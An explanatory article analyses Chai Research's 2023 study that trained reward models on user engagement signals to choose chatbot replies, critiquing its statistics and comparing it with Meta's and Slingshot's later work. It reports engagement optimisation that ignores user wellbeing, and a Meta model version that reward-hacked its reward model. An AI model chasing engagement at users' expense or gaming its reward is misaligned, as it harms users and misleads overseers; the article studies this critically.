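# Rewarding chatbots for user engagement: the 2023 Chai Research study

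## How the system turned user behaviour into a choice of replies

In March 2023 Chai Research, which makes the companion-chatbot app Chai, reported that conversations on the app were up to 70% longer when a second model, trained on signs of user engagement, picked each reply. In a separate experiment, a version of the same method raised the share of new users still active on day 30 by just over 30%.

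Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) reported both gains in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, relative to the same chatbot without the second model. Most of the authors worked at Chai Research, so the company was testing its own product on its own customers. The others came from Seamless Capital, a trading firm that Chai's founder had also started, and from the Machine Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Cambridge. "Engagement" here means how much people use a chatbot, judged by behaviour such as continuing a conversation or coming back another day, and does not measure whether the chatbot does them any good.

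### The app

Chai users talk to characters that other users have made, such as friends, mentors and figures from fiction. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes how a user makes a character by picking keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent", uploading a picture, choosing a name and publishing the result for everyone else. One language model produced the replies of all these characters, and the keywords only steered it. A change to the way the app picked replies could therefore affect thousands of characters at once.

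The founder, William Beauchamp, described the app's beginnings in the Latent Space podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. His early bots for news and recipes attracted almost nobody. Then his sister wrote a therapist bot, and about 20 people spent an average of 20 minutes on the app. Beauchamp concluded that people wanted the conversation itself more than any information in it, which partly explains why the company later treated long conversations as a sign of quality.

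The size of the app is less clear than the paper's title suggests. Irvine and colleagues refer to "millions of daily users", but in their appendix they count 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022, including every one in which the user sent at least one message. At most about half a million people can therefore have chatted that day. Beauchamp recalled roughly 100,000 daily users around the end of 2022, and Chai Research's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 600,000 to 800,000 a day and 4 million a month for February 2024. "Millions" is probably accurate for monthly or cumulative users.

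### Many possible replies, and a model to score them

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same message soon pick different tokens, and the replies diverge from there.

Chai's settings kept this randomness fairly low. The company listed them in the description of its largest reward model, *gpt2 xl retry and continue 12m reward model*. A "temperature" of 0.72 made likely tokens even more likely to be drawn, and a "top-p" of 0.725 limited the draw to the smallest set of tokens that together held 72.5% of the probability. No reply could exceed 64 tokens.

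The system chooses among possible replies using a reward model, which gives each one a score. Developers usually pay people to rank replies and then fit the reward model to their rankings, a method OpenAI made popular with InstructGPT in 2022. Irvine and colleagues modelled their pipeline on InstructGPT but dropped the paid rankings, because ranking the tens of thousands of replies needed for each system is slow and expensive, and because people find it hard to judge how engaging a reply is to somebody else. Chai Research went further on its blog and called manual annotation inaccurate and biased for this purpose.

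Users of the app either answer or stop, and either accept a reply or ask for another. Irvine and colleagues treated these actions as labels, assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and are more likely to return. Such labels are called pseudo-labels because nobody assigned them by hand.

### The chatbot and the data

The chatbot was GPT-J 6B, an openly available language model with six billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), further trained on novels and other literature. Irvine and colleagues also tried training on ordinary dialogue and found that it made the replies bland, whereas literature, which includes screenplays and plenty of dialogue, made them more captivating. They give no measurements for this comparison. They point to a model called lit-6B, and PromptLayer's catalogue entry *lit-6B* lists its training text as two gigabytes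 of light novels, erotica and annotated literature. That text influenced every candidate reply that the reward models later evaluated.

For the reward models, Chai compiled 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a chatbot reply. A conversation with six replies appears six times, cut off after a different reply each time. For each partial conversation, the dataset records the turn number, how many more messages the user sent, whether the user asked for a new reply, and the star rating if there was one. Because the dataset stores the number of later messages rather than a good-or-bad label, the researchers could change their definition of a good reply without collecting new data.

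### What counted as a good reply

Irvine and colleagues tried four kinds of label. Each sorts replies into good (1) and bad (0).

The continuation label marks a reply as good if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K=1, a reply is good if the user answered it at all. With K=2, the last two replies of every conversation count as bad.

The retry label marks a reply as bad if the user pressed the button that regenerates it, and as good otherwise. It does not depend on how long the conversation lasted.

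The combined label requires both: the user continued and did not ask for a retry.

The star-rating label marks a reply as good if the user gave it at least S stars out of four. It is the only one of the four labels based on users' explicit judgements. Ratings are scarce because the app asked for them on just 5% of replies, and they are heavily skewed, with 84.3% at four stars and only 1.6% at one star.

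Take a conversation with six replies in which the user asked for a retry of reply 3, and set K=2.

| Reply | User messages after it | Continuation label | Retry label | Combined label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | good | good | good |
| 2 | 4 | good | good | good |
| 3 | 3 | good | bad | bad |
| 4 | 2 | good | good | good |
| 5 | 1 | bad | good | bad |
| 6 | 0 | bad | good | bad |

The continuation and retry labels differ on half of these replies. Reply 3 has a positive continuation label because the user kept talking after rejecting it.

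Readers who check this table against the paper will run into a slip. Equation 6 assigns the value 1 to replies 1 through N−K+1 and the value 0 to replies N−K+1 through N, where N is the length of the conversation. With six replies and K=2, reply 5 lands in both classes. The prose settles it: K is the number of user messages that must follow a reply for it to count as engaging, and only one message follows reply 5, so reply 5 is bad. (The paper has other loose ends, among them an "X%" where a result should be.)

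All these labels are noisy, especially the continuation label. A conversation can end because the last reply was dull, but also because the user had to leave or reached the app's message limit. People without a subscription could send at most 70 messages a day, and Irvine and colleagues found a visible spike in the number of conversations of exactly that length. The replies just before the cap would get a bad label whatever their quality. With millions of examples, such accidents may largely average out, as long as they have little to do with what the chatbot wrote. A satisfying goodbye is a harder case because the reply itself helps to end the conversation, and it gets a bad label whenever it does.

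Such signals accumulate quickly. According to a post on the company's blog, the app was then sending over 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%, and a conversation had roughly 11 replies. That comes to about 14 million retries, 2.1 million edits, 700,000 ratings and 6 million ended conversations a day, with twenty retries for each rating. Chai sampled 170 million rows from this data, more than three times as many as in the paper's dataset.

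The paper's labels do not include edits, where the user rewrites the chatbot's reply. Chai Research interpreted edits as a sign of serious frustration after several failed retries, though a user might also edit a reply during a role-play to steer the story. The company also tried training a separate reward model for each signal and adding the scores. This did no significantly better than one model trained on a joint label and was harder to run, so Chai kept the single model.

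### The reward model

The reward models were versions of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model from OpenAI, in four sizes: 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest has about 2% as many parameters as the chatbot whose replies it scored. Irvine and colleagues added a small classification layer so that the network scored a whole reply instead of predicting the next word.

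In the paper's notation, the score is a probability:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i,\, u_{1:i},\, r_{1:i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the reply being considered, $u_{1:i}$ is everything the user has written so far, $r_{1:i-1}$ is the chatbot's earlier replies, and $y_i$ is the label. With the continuation label and K=2, $R$ is the predicted chance that the user will send at least two more messages, given the conversation so far and this reply.

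Training was ordinary classification. For each row the model produced a probability, and the training procedure adjusted all of its weights to reduce the loss

$$-\left[\,y_i \log R(r_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-R(r_i))\,\right]$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to replies with good labels and a low one to replies with bad labels. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Chai Research sampled 12 million of the 50 million rows and went through them twice. That model reads at most 256 tokens and drops the oldest text first, so the "history" in the formula is in practice the last stretch of the conversation. The company's description also warns that nobody optimised the model for harmlessness, truthfulness or helpfulness. User actions on the app were its only training signal.

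### Picking the winner

When a user sends a message, the chatbot generates N candidate replies, the reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score:

$$r_i = \underset{r \in S}{\arg\max}\; R(r), \qquad S = \{r_i^1, r_i^2, \dots, r_i^N\}$$

This is best-of-N selection (N now means the number of candidates; the paper uses the letter for both). The default was N=4.

Suppose a user writes that they handed in their notice at work today. The chatbot generates four candidate replies, and the reward model scores each one. The replies and scores are invented for this example.

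| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| "Oh, okay. That's nice." | 0.78 |
| "Wow! What did your boss say when you told her?" | 0.93 |
| "Congratulations. Get an early night, you've earned it." | 0.81 |
| "I'm proud of you. I know how long you've wanted this." | 0.89 |

The app sends the question about the boss. The advice to get some sleep might be the kindest of the four replies, but kindness affects the score only to the extent that it predicts another message from the user.

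All four candidates answer the same user after the same history. If this user were much less talkative, all four scores would drop, but the question about the boss would probably still score highest. Anything that raises or lowers every score alike doesn't change which reply is chosen, so the scores can be quite wrong as probabilities and still rank the replies well.

Chai's labels are harder to learn from than rankings by paid annotators, who compare several answers to the same prompt. The labels mostly compare replies across different users and conversations, so the reward model has to separate the effect of the reply from everything else. For example, it can reduce its loss by learning that people who write long messages tend to write another one, which is true but doesn't help it choose between four replies to the same person. This difficulty may be part of the reason Chai needed so many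 rows of data.

Larger values of N give the reward model more replies to choose from, but doubling N also doubles the cost of generating them, and users dislike waiting. Irvine and colleagues settled on four as a compromise. By the time of the Latent Space interview, Chai was generating 16 candidates per message. Beauchamp explained that the app never shows a reply word by word as it is written because the reward model can only compare complete replies.

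### How far selection can move the chatbot

Best-of-N selection does not change the chatbot's weights. Irvine and colleagues presented it as a first step towards reinforcement learning, which would adjust those weights to make high-scoring replies more common. With selection alone, the app can only send replies that GPT-J could already have written. A reply must be among the N draws to be sent, so selection can make it at most N times as likely as before. With N=4, a reply that the chatbot would write once in a thousand attempts is sent at most four times in a thousand.

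A tighter statement covers the whole distribution of replies. The standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: take each reply the new system sends, find how many times likelier it has become, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that for best-of-N selection

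$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound is about 0.64 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for N=4 and 1.84 nats for N=16. Converted back into ratios, this means selection makes a typical reply that the app sends at most about 1.9 times as likely when N=4 and 6.3 times as likely when N=16.

Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disproved that with a model that has only two possible outputs, each with probability one half. The shift in that model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large N becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when every possible reply is improbable, so the candidates rarely include duplicates. Free-form chat often meets that condition, though Chai's tight sampling settings and short replies would have produced some duplicates.

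The bound applies to a single reply. Each selected reply becomes part of the history for the next, so the shifts add up over a conversation. With N=4, the limit for a conversation of ten replies is about 6.4 nats, ten times the limit for one reply, even if users react to the same words exactly as they did before.

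## How much longer conversations became, and where the 70% comes from

In Chai's live tests, choosing among just four candidate replies lengthened the average conversation by about half. Irvine and colleagues report a gain of "up to 70%" in their summary but never say which system achieved it.

### How the tests measured length

The study's main measure is mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of user messages per conversation. For a set of conversations $\mathcal{D}$,

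$$\mathrm{MCL}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|$$

where $|C|$ is the number of turns in conversation $C$. Each turn pairs a user message with a chatbot reply, so it makes little difference that Chai Research, on its blog, counted the replies instead.

The company used mean conversation length (MCL) as a stand-in for its main target, retention, which is the share of new users who are still active on a given day after joining. A retention test takes a month, and a bad chatbot can spoil the app for everyone in the test during that time. Half a day was usually enough to measure MCL.

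Chai tested conversation length with A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions of a product and compare their behaviour. It drew separate groups from its new and existing users. One group talked to the chatbot without a reward model (the baseline), and each of the others talked to the same chatbot with a reward model picking its replies. Chai tracked the groups for twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 conversations by then. A test this short cannot show whether existing users were partly responding to the novelty of slightly different replies.

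The "millions of users" in the paper's title are the platform's users. A test group could be as small as 20,000 conversations, possibly from fewer than 20,000 people. In their summary, Irvine and colleagues say the 70% figure comes from groups of 10,000 new users, but in their methods section they describe such groups only for the retention test.

All the results are percentages relative to the baseline group in the same test. The researchers avoided comparing raw lengths across tests because they ran the tests at different times of day and year, with different mixes of users. They do not publish the raw averages, so a reader cannot tell how many messages a 50% gain added. They also do not define their margins of error, but they describe a difference of 30.93 ± 2.99 as ten sigma, so each margin is presumably one standard error. A 95% confidence interval would be about twice as wide.

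### What made conversations longer

GPT-2 takes 1,024 tokens of input, and the last three turns of a conversation rarely fill that space, so the researchers padded the text with filler. In an early test, a small reward model trained on 90,000 rows lengthened conversations by 10.50% ± 1.46% when the filler came after the text, but produced no gain (−0.63% ± 1.41%) when the filler came before it. Both versions chose among candidate replies, so the gain must have come from the reward model's ability to tell good candidates from bad ones.

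More training data helped steadily. In three tests, Irvine and colleagues trained the smallest reward model on between 62,000 and 48 million rows, always with a continuation label and four candidates. They summarised the results with a fitted line:

$$\text{gain in \%} = 11.44\,\log_{10}(\text{rows}) - 50.30 + 14.01\,T$$

Here $T$ is 1 for the runs with improved settings and 0 for the others. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 11.4 percentage points. On this line, the gain is 18% for a million rows with the original settings and 48% for 24 million rows with the improved ones.

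The 14-point jump between the settings is harder to explain. With the improved settings, the reward model saw the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of the last three turns, and a reply counted as good only if the user sent at least two more messages instead of one. Separate tests of these choices found little benefit. Reading 256 tokens beat reading 128 by 2.65% ± 1.30%, and 512 did no better than 256. Requiring four further messages was, if anything, slightly worse than requiring two. Chai Research described the benefit of tuning either setting as very marginal. The runs with the original settings stopped at 4 million rows and those with the improved settings started at 6 million, so the researchers never compared the two on the same amount of data. Some of the 14 points may come from differences between the tests.

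The choice of label mattered more than any of these settings. The table shows the gain in MCL for reward models all trained on 12 million rows.

| Label | Parameters in the reward model | Gain in MCL |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 774 million | +50.87% ± 1.65% |
| Retry | 774 million | +20.59% ± 1.48% |
| Combined | 124 million | +27.95% ± 1.29% |
| Combined | 355 million | +29.68% ± 1.30% |
| Combined | 774 million | +32.95% ± 1.32% |
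| Combined | 1.5 billion | +32.82% ± 1.31% |

The continuation label has a built-in advantage here, as Irvine and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends directly on how long conversations last, as MCL does. The retry label's 20.59% gain is more surprising, because that label doesn't depend on length. Users apparently stayed longer when the app sent fewer replies they would have rejected. This gain also grew with more data, from 8.58% at 1.5 million rows.

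A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.70% ± 2.54%, and one that predicted at least three stars lengthened them by 9.81% ± 2.57%. Predicting the full four stars brought no clear gain (1.24% ± 2.47%), so avoiding bad replies seems to matter more for length than favouring the best ones. Irvine and colleagues describe these gains as much lower than those from the continuation and combined labels. Limited data may explain the difference. The app asked for ratings on only 5% of replies, which would leave about 2.5 million rated rows out of 50 million, and the retry label did no better with that little data.

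A larger reward model helped only slightly. Increasing its size from 124 million to 774 million parameters added five points, and increasing it further to 1.5 billion added nothing. The researchers estimated that ten times as many parameters would add 5.0 ± 1.1 points, less than half the gain from ten times as much data. This suited Chai, whose users produced new data every day at no extra charge.

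The researchers also tested the reward model with Pygmalion, another fine-tuned version of GPT-J. With no reward model on either chatbot, Pygmalion's conversations were 16.40% ± 2.71% longer than those of Chai's own chatbot. With the smallest combined-label reward model, Pygmalion's were 54.33% ± 3.08% longer than the same baseline. The reward model therefore lengthened Pygmalion's conversations by about 33% (1.5433 ÷ 1.1640), close to the 36.87% ± 2.89% increase with Chai's chatbot in the same test. This was a fairly easy test, because both chatbots started from the same base model.

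The reward model that gained 36.87% had gained only 27.95% with the same chatbot in the test of model sizes. The gap is nearly three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Reporting gains relative to a baseline evidently did not remove all the differences between times and groups of users, so small differences between separate tests mean little.

### More candidates and longer waits

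Going from four candidates to eight lengthened conversations by a further 6.54% ± 1.35%, and going from eight to sixteen lengthened them by another 6.90% ± 1.32%. Irvine and colleagues still kept four as their default because of cost and delay.

To measure the effect of delay, they made the baseline chatbot artificially slow. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.01% ± 0.68%, and two seconds shortened them by 6.10% ± 0.65%. Each additional candidate added about 26 milliseconds, which works out at a loss of 0.078 percentage points. Doubling from $n$ candidates to $2n$ adds $n$ of these small delays and brings a gain of about 6.72 points, so doubling stops paying when

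$$0.078\,n \approx 6.72, \qquad n \approx 86$$

On these numbers, delay was not a reason to stop at four candidates. Using 32 would have added about 0.7 seconds of delay, which meant a loss of roughly two points against a gain of around 20. Yet Chai Research reported on its blog that delay made it infeasible to test 32 or more. Perhaps generation slowed down more sharply at that scale than the paper's estimate allows. Cost was probably the stronger reason for the default of four.

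### The source of the 70%

A gain of 70% does not appear in the text or tables of the paper's body. The highest gains there are 50.87% for Chai's own chatbot and 54.33% for Pygmalion. More data cannot account for the difference, because on the fitted line a system with four candidates would need about two billion rows to reach 70%, about 40 times as many as Chai had compiled.

The most likely source is the test with 16 candidates. Irvine and colleagues plotted the gain over the baseline for each number of candidates in a chart, but in the text they give only the increases from four to eight and from eight to sixteen. The test used the smallest reward model with the improved settings. If that model had learned from 24 million rows, the fitted line gives a gain of 48% with four candidates, and multiplying by the two increases gives

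$$1.48 \times 1.0654 \times 1.0690 \approx 1.69$$

or a gain of 69%. If the increases are percentage points and should be added instead, the total is about 62%. This is an inference, since the researchers do not state how many rows the model in this test had learned from.

If the inference is right, the 70% comes from a setting that Chai did not adopt at the time. The researchers returned to using four candidates for their later experiments, including the thirty-day retention test.

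### The conversations that the average leaves out

Most conversations on the app were short, but a few were very long. On 25 October 2022, half of them had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest 530 or so therefore contained more messages than the shortest 265,000 combined.

Irvine and colleagues compared this pattern to a power law in which the probability of a conversation with $k$ messages is proportional to $k^{-1.8}$. Mark Newman explained in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that a power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite mean. Any real sample still has a finite average, but it doesn't settle on a fixed value as the sample grows, and a single very long conversation can make it much higher in one test than in another.

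Irvine and colleagues blame the variance, which is infinite for exponents up to 3, and write that the sample mean then fails to converge. That is a mistake, because a sample mean does converge, if slowly, whenever the true mean is finite. With an exponent of 1.8, the mean itself is infinite. (Their own percentages suggest that the exponent is closer to 2. Between 500 and 5,000 messages, the share of conversations that are longer still falls about twelvefold, whereas an exponent of 1.8 would give a sixfold fall. Even then, a handful of conversations would dominate the average.)

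In an appendix at the very end of the paper, the researchers redefine mean conversation length (MCL) as the average length of conversations with at most 100 messages. This definition presumably applies to all the length results.

This cut makes the average stable, but it also removes different conversations from each group being compared. Suppose three conversations have 10, 20 and 90 messages, an average of 40, and a better reward model makes each of them 20% longer. The longest now has 108 messages, which exceeds the limit, so it drops out. The other two have 12 and 24, and the average falls by 55% to 18.

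The distortion is much smaller across thousands of conversations, most of them short. If lengths followed the 1.8 power law exactly and every conversation grew by 20%, MCL would rise by about 14%. The cut may therefore have made Chai's gains look smaller than they were. It could also make a bad system look better, since a reward model that drove users away after 90 messages instead of 120 would raise MCL.

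It is unclear whether the cut falls at 100 messages in total or 100 from the user. The shortest conversation in the same appendix has two messages, one from the chatbot and one from the user, which suggests that both sides count. But the spike at exactly 70, the daily limit for free users, suggests that only the user's messages count. If so, only subscribers could pass 100 in a single day, and the cut mostly removes their longest conversations. The daily limit also held the gains down, because free users who had used all 70 messages on a conversation could not continue it that day, however engaging the replies were. Chai Research later relaxed the limit to 70 messages every three hours.

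Another weakness of MCL is that it averages over conversations rather than people. Someone who sends 30 messages to one character has a longer average conversation than someone who sends ten to each of three characters, though both send 30 messages. MCL could therefore rise because people stayed with one character, even if they sent no more messages in total. Irvine and colleagues do not report messages per user, which would show whether people sent more messages overall.

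By January 2024, Chai's researchers were using a different measure. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compared chatbots by the average time each visiting user spent on the app. Each user counts as either active or inactive at any moment, so one very long conversation cannot dominate the result, and switching characters does not affect it. The 100-message limit would also have been a problem by then. In the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp put a typical session at about 90 minutes and 150 messages, although one session can include several conversations.

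### What 70% means for a single reply

A small drop in the chance that a user stops after each reply is enough to make conversations 70% longer. Suppose a user has the same chance $q$ of stopping after every reply, so the average conversation has $1/q$ replies. Chai Research put the average at roughly 11 replies, which makes $q$ 9.1%. A 70% increase raises the average to 18.7 replies and lowers $q$ to 5.3%. This means that about once in every 27 replies, a user who would have left sends another message instead.

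The constant chance of stopping is an idealisation. With an average of 11 replies, it would mean that only about one conversation in 14,000 went past 100 replies, whereas more than 1% of Chai's conversations passed 500 messages. In reality, people become less likely to stop the longer they talk. Under the 1.8 power law, the chance of stopping is about 8% at the tenth message and 0.8% at the hundredth. Since half of all conversations end within ten messages, many of the departures that a reward model could prevent come early.

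## Whether longer conversations brought users back

One experiment in Chai's 2023 study tracked conversation length and retention in the same users. All three reward models in the experiment raised both, but the model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least.

### The thirty-day test

Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models of the smallest size, one each on the continuation, retry and combined labels. Each model picked replies for its own group of new users, and a fourth group had the baseline chatbot. Each user had the same system for thirty days but could talk to as many characters as they liked. According to the methods section, each retention group had at least 10,000 users.

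On its blog, Chai Research counts a new user as retained on day 30 if they send at least one message that day. Messages on other days don't affect the measure, so someone who chats daily for 29 days and skips the thirtieth is not counted.

| Label | Gain in MCL | Change in retry rate | Gain in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4% |
| Retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5% |
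| Combined | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5% |

(The paper lists the retry figures as negative "improvements", which presumably means that users asked for fewer retries.)

In their summary, Irvine and colleagues write that lengthening conversations by up to 70% "translates to a more than 30% increase in user retention". The two figures come from different experiments. The 70% probably comes from a short test with 16 candidates, whereas the system that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The researchers do not report how the system behind the 70% figure affected retention.

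Longer conversations cannot explain most of the retention gains either, so something else about the replies must have brought people back. With the continuation label, each 1% gain in MCL came with a gain of about 0.5% in retention. At that rate, the retry label's 3.6% gain in MCL would have raised retention by about 2%, and the combined label's 16.8% gain by about 9%, but retention actually rose by 24.7% and 30.3%. Even if the continuation label's true retention gain was 21%, near the top of its plausible range, the predicted gains would be only 3% and 15%.

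The retry rate fell by about the same amount in all three groups, and fell most with the continuation label, so the number of rejected replies alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in retention. Perhaps the models trained on retries prevented the few replies bad enough to make someone leave the app, while the continuation model prevented a similar number of milder failures. The retry rate would count both equally. Irvine and colleagues offer no explanation, and their published averages are not enough to determine the cause.

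### How firm the ranking is

The paper does not define the margins on retention. If they are standard errors, as the margins on length seem to be, and each group had 10,000 users, margins of this size imply that about 12% of the baseline group was active on day 30. If they are 95% intervals, the figure would be about a third, which would be remarkably high for a consumer app, so standard errors are more likely. In that case, roughly 16 of every 100 new users were still active on day 30 with the combined label, compared with 12 in the baseline group. Irvine and colleagues do not publish the raw rates, and larger groups would imply lower rates.

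The combined label's lead over the continuation label is 18.2 points, or about 2.9 standard errors if the two estimates are independent. The retry label's lead over the continuation label is 12.6 points, about two standard errors. The gap between the combined and retry labels is only 5.6 points, less than one standard error, and could easily be noise. (Because all three estimates share a baseline group, these calculations probably understate the evidence a little.)

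The clearest comparison is therefore between the continuation and combined labels. Adding the condition that the user did not ask for a retry lowered conversation length by about seven points and raised retention by 18 points.

Three labels are still very few, and the researchers tested one trained model for each, so some of the differences may come from the particular models rather than the labels. The results also don't suggest that longer conversations put people off. The combined label beat the retry label on length and did at least as well on retention, and every reward model beat the baseline on both. The test gives good reason to doubt that Chai could rank reward models by conversation length, as it was doing.

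Chai usually ran a retention test only when a system beat the previous best on MCL. In the short tests with 12 million rows, the combined label lengthened conversations much less than the continuation label did. If Chai had applied this rule strictly after training that continuation model, it would not have tested the combined label for retention.

In the Latent Space interview, Beauchamp called waiting thirty days "insanely slow" and said Chai had cut the wait to about three hours. A three-hour test only helps if it ranks systems in the same order as the thirty-day test.

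The retention gains also grew during the month, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. If the combined label's gain started at zero on day 1, it would have been about 17% by day 7, so a one-week test would have shown a little over half of the month's gain. Irvine and colleagues infer from this pattern that the share of users who remain decays exponentially. A power law fits the pattern better, because if the two groups decayed exponentially at different rates, the logarithm of the ratio between them would grow in proportion to the number of days, not its logarithm. Chai's researchers later used a power law for retention in *Blending Is All You Need*.

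### Smaller gains in length over thirty days

The same labels lengthened conversations much more in the twelve-hour tests than over thirty days. The smallest combined-label model increased conversation length by 27.95% and 36.87% in two twelve-hour tests, but a combined-label model of that size increased it by 16.8% over thirty days. With the continuation label, the increase was 50.87% in the short test and 23.6% over thirty days. With the retry label, it was 20.59% and 3.6%, although the short tests of these two labels used a larger reward model.

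Model size probably explains only about five points. The amount of training data could explain more, since the researchers do not say how many rows the thirty-day models were trained on. The line they fitted to their short tests predicts that a continuation model with the original settings would gain 23.6% from about three million rows, a quarter of the number used for the 50.87% figure.

Another difference is that the short tests included existing users, for whom novelty may have inflated the gains, while the long test included only new users and followed them past their first day.

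Retention also changes whose conversations enter the average. Suppose a reward model leads some half-interested people to keep using the app, and they have short conversations. The group's MCL falls, although nobody's conversations got shorter. MCL can also rise this way if the extra people who stay are unusually talkative. Random assignment makes the groups alike on day 1, but by day 20 the people still chatting in one group may differ from those in another. Day-30 retention avoids this problem because it counts everyone who started, but it affects the thirty-day MCL figures, which the 100-message limit on MCL also distorts.

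### Chai's 2024 test

Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the conversations Chai released with the study. A reanalysis could not repeat the retention test, because the fields Irvine and colleagues describe do not include whether the user came back another day.

Chai reported its next large test in *Blending Is All You Need*. "Blending" means that the app picks one of several chatbots at random to write each reply in a conversation. The researchers blended three chatbots with 6 to 13 billion parameters and compared the blend with each chatbot alone and with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The blend had higher engagement and retention than GPT-3.5.

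All three of Chai's chatbots used a reward model like the one in the 2023 study, and no group of users had the same chatbots without one, so the experiment did not retest the method. It does suggest a limit to what the method could do, since each of the three small chatbots on its own had lower engagement than GPT-3.5, which had no reward model as far as the paper describes it. The size of the groups is uncertain because a figure caption gives 5,000 users each and the main text gives at least 10,000.

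Chai's blog post on the 2023 work calls retention the company's "north star", but the 2024 paper makes time spent per visiting user its main objective. It describes retention as a useful industry standard that may not match what really matters. The two measures again gave different results for one chatbot. Vicuna, the 13-billion-parameter model, was close to the comparison chatbot, Pygmalion, on time spent. It retained fewer users at first but then lost them more slowly, and the researchers estimated that it would take about a year to catch up with the blend on retention.

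On its *AI Post Training* page, Chai Research attributes a 30% improvement in retention to blending rather than the reward model. This figure is easy to confuse with the 30% in the 2023 result.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

The closest large comparison comes from Meta, which lets people create and chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind those characters, all built on Llama 3.1. Meta released eight of them after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one.

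The researchers distinguished two kinds of engagement, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week (presumably days) in which a user was active. Depth is the average total engagement of users who were active at all. Breadth is closer to retention, and depth is closer to conversation length. However, depth totals each user's engagement over the whole week, whereas mean conversation length (MCL) averages over individual conversations.

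Seven of the eight versions improved on the one before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

| Version | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Version 14 gained almost twice as much breadth as version 11 but much less depth. In a smaller experiment, Meta trained two copies of a model on prompts from different periods, and the copy with more recent prompts scored 10.6% higher in depth but only 1.6% higher in breadth. As in Chai's test, a large gain in how much people chatted poorly predicted how much more often they came back. But the two measures are not independent. They usually rose together, and a user who returns on more days has more time to build up depth.

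Version 12 failed because it had learned to write replies that its reward model scored too highly. Meta checked each new version by measuring how often the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on conversations from real users but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testers. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning had pushed version 12 towards replies unlike these. Versions 11 and 12 also used many more emojis than earlier ones. Afterwards the researchers treated a win rate above 65% as a warning and aimed for about 60%.

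Chai's system was less prone to this failure, because choosing among four candidate replies can't change a chatbot's behavior nearly as much as retraining it can. Version 12 earned high scores without changing what users did. Chai's continuation model did lengthen conversations, but it raised retention less than models trained on other labels.

### Why Meta relied on annotators

Meta also trained models to predict user behaviour, including one that estimated the chance that the user would continue within ten minutes. This is nearly the same as Chai's continuation label with K=1. In a small study, the model's scores agreed well with those of Meta's main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' choices between pairs of replies. Nie and colleagues still concluded that predictions of user behaviour were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They used predicted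 continuation and predicted thumbs-up only to help rank candidate replies when selecting training data, and relied mainly on the annotators.

Two of their reasons apply directly to Chai's labels. The share of good labels varied a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so a model could score well by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier. Both shortcuts matter less in Chai's system, because an error shared by all the candidate replies does not change which one it picks.

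Meta's data support one of Chai's reasons for avoiding annotators, that people find it hard to judge what will engage somebody else. On pairs judged by a single annotator, Meta's trained reward models barely improved on the untrained model's 59% accuracy. On pairs where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%. One annotator's opinion is evidently very noisy, but Meta's live results suggest that many opinions together can still guide training.

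The sizes of Meta's gains and Chai's cannot be compared directly. Meta measured each version against the previous one, which had already gone through the same process, while Chai measured against a chatbot with no reward model. Meta's tests lasted a week, and Chai's retention test lasted a month. Meta's versions also changed in several ways at once, so no group in these tests isolates the effect of rewarding engagement. For example, letting users request images added 1.7% to breadth in version 9, and letting the model offer images unprompted helped version 10.

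### Retention without longer conversations

In a more recent test, more users came back even though sessions became shorter. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week comparison of a newly trained version of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, with the existing one, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who came back within seven days was 2.60 percentage points higher with the new version (p = 0.0015), and sessions were 19% shorter. The total time each user spent chatting did not differ significantly.

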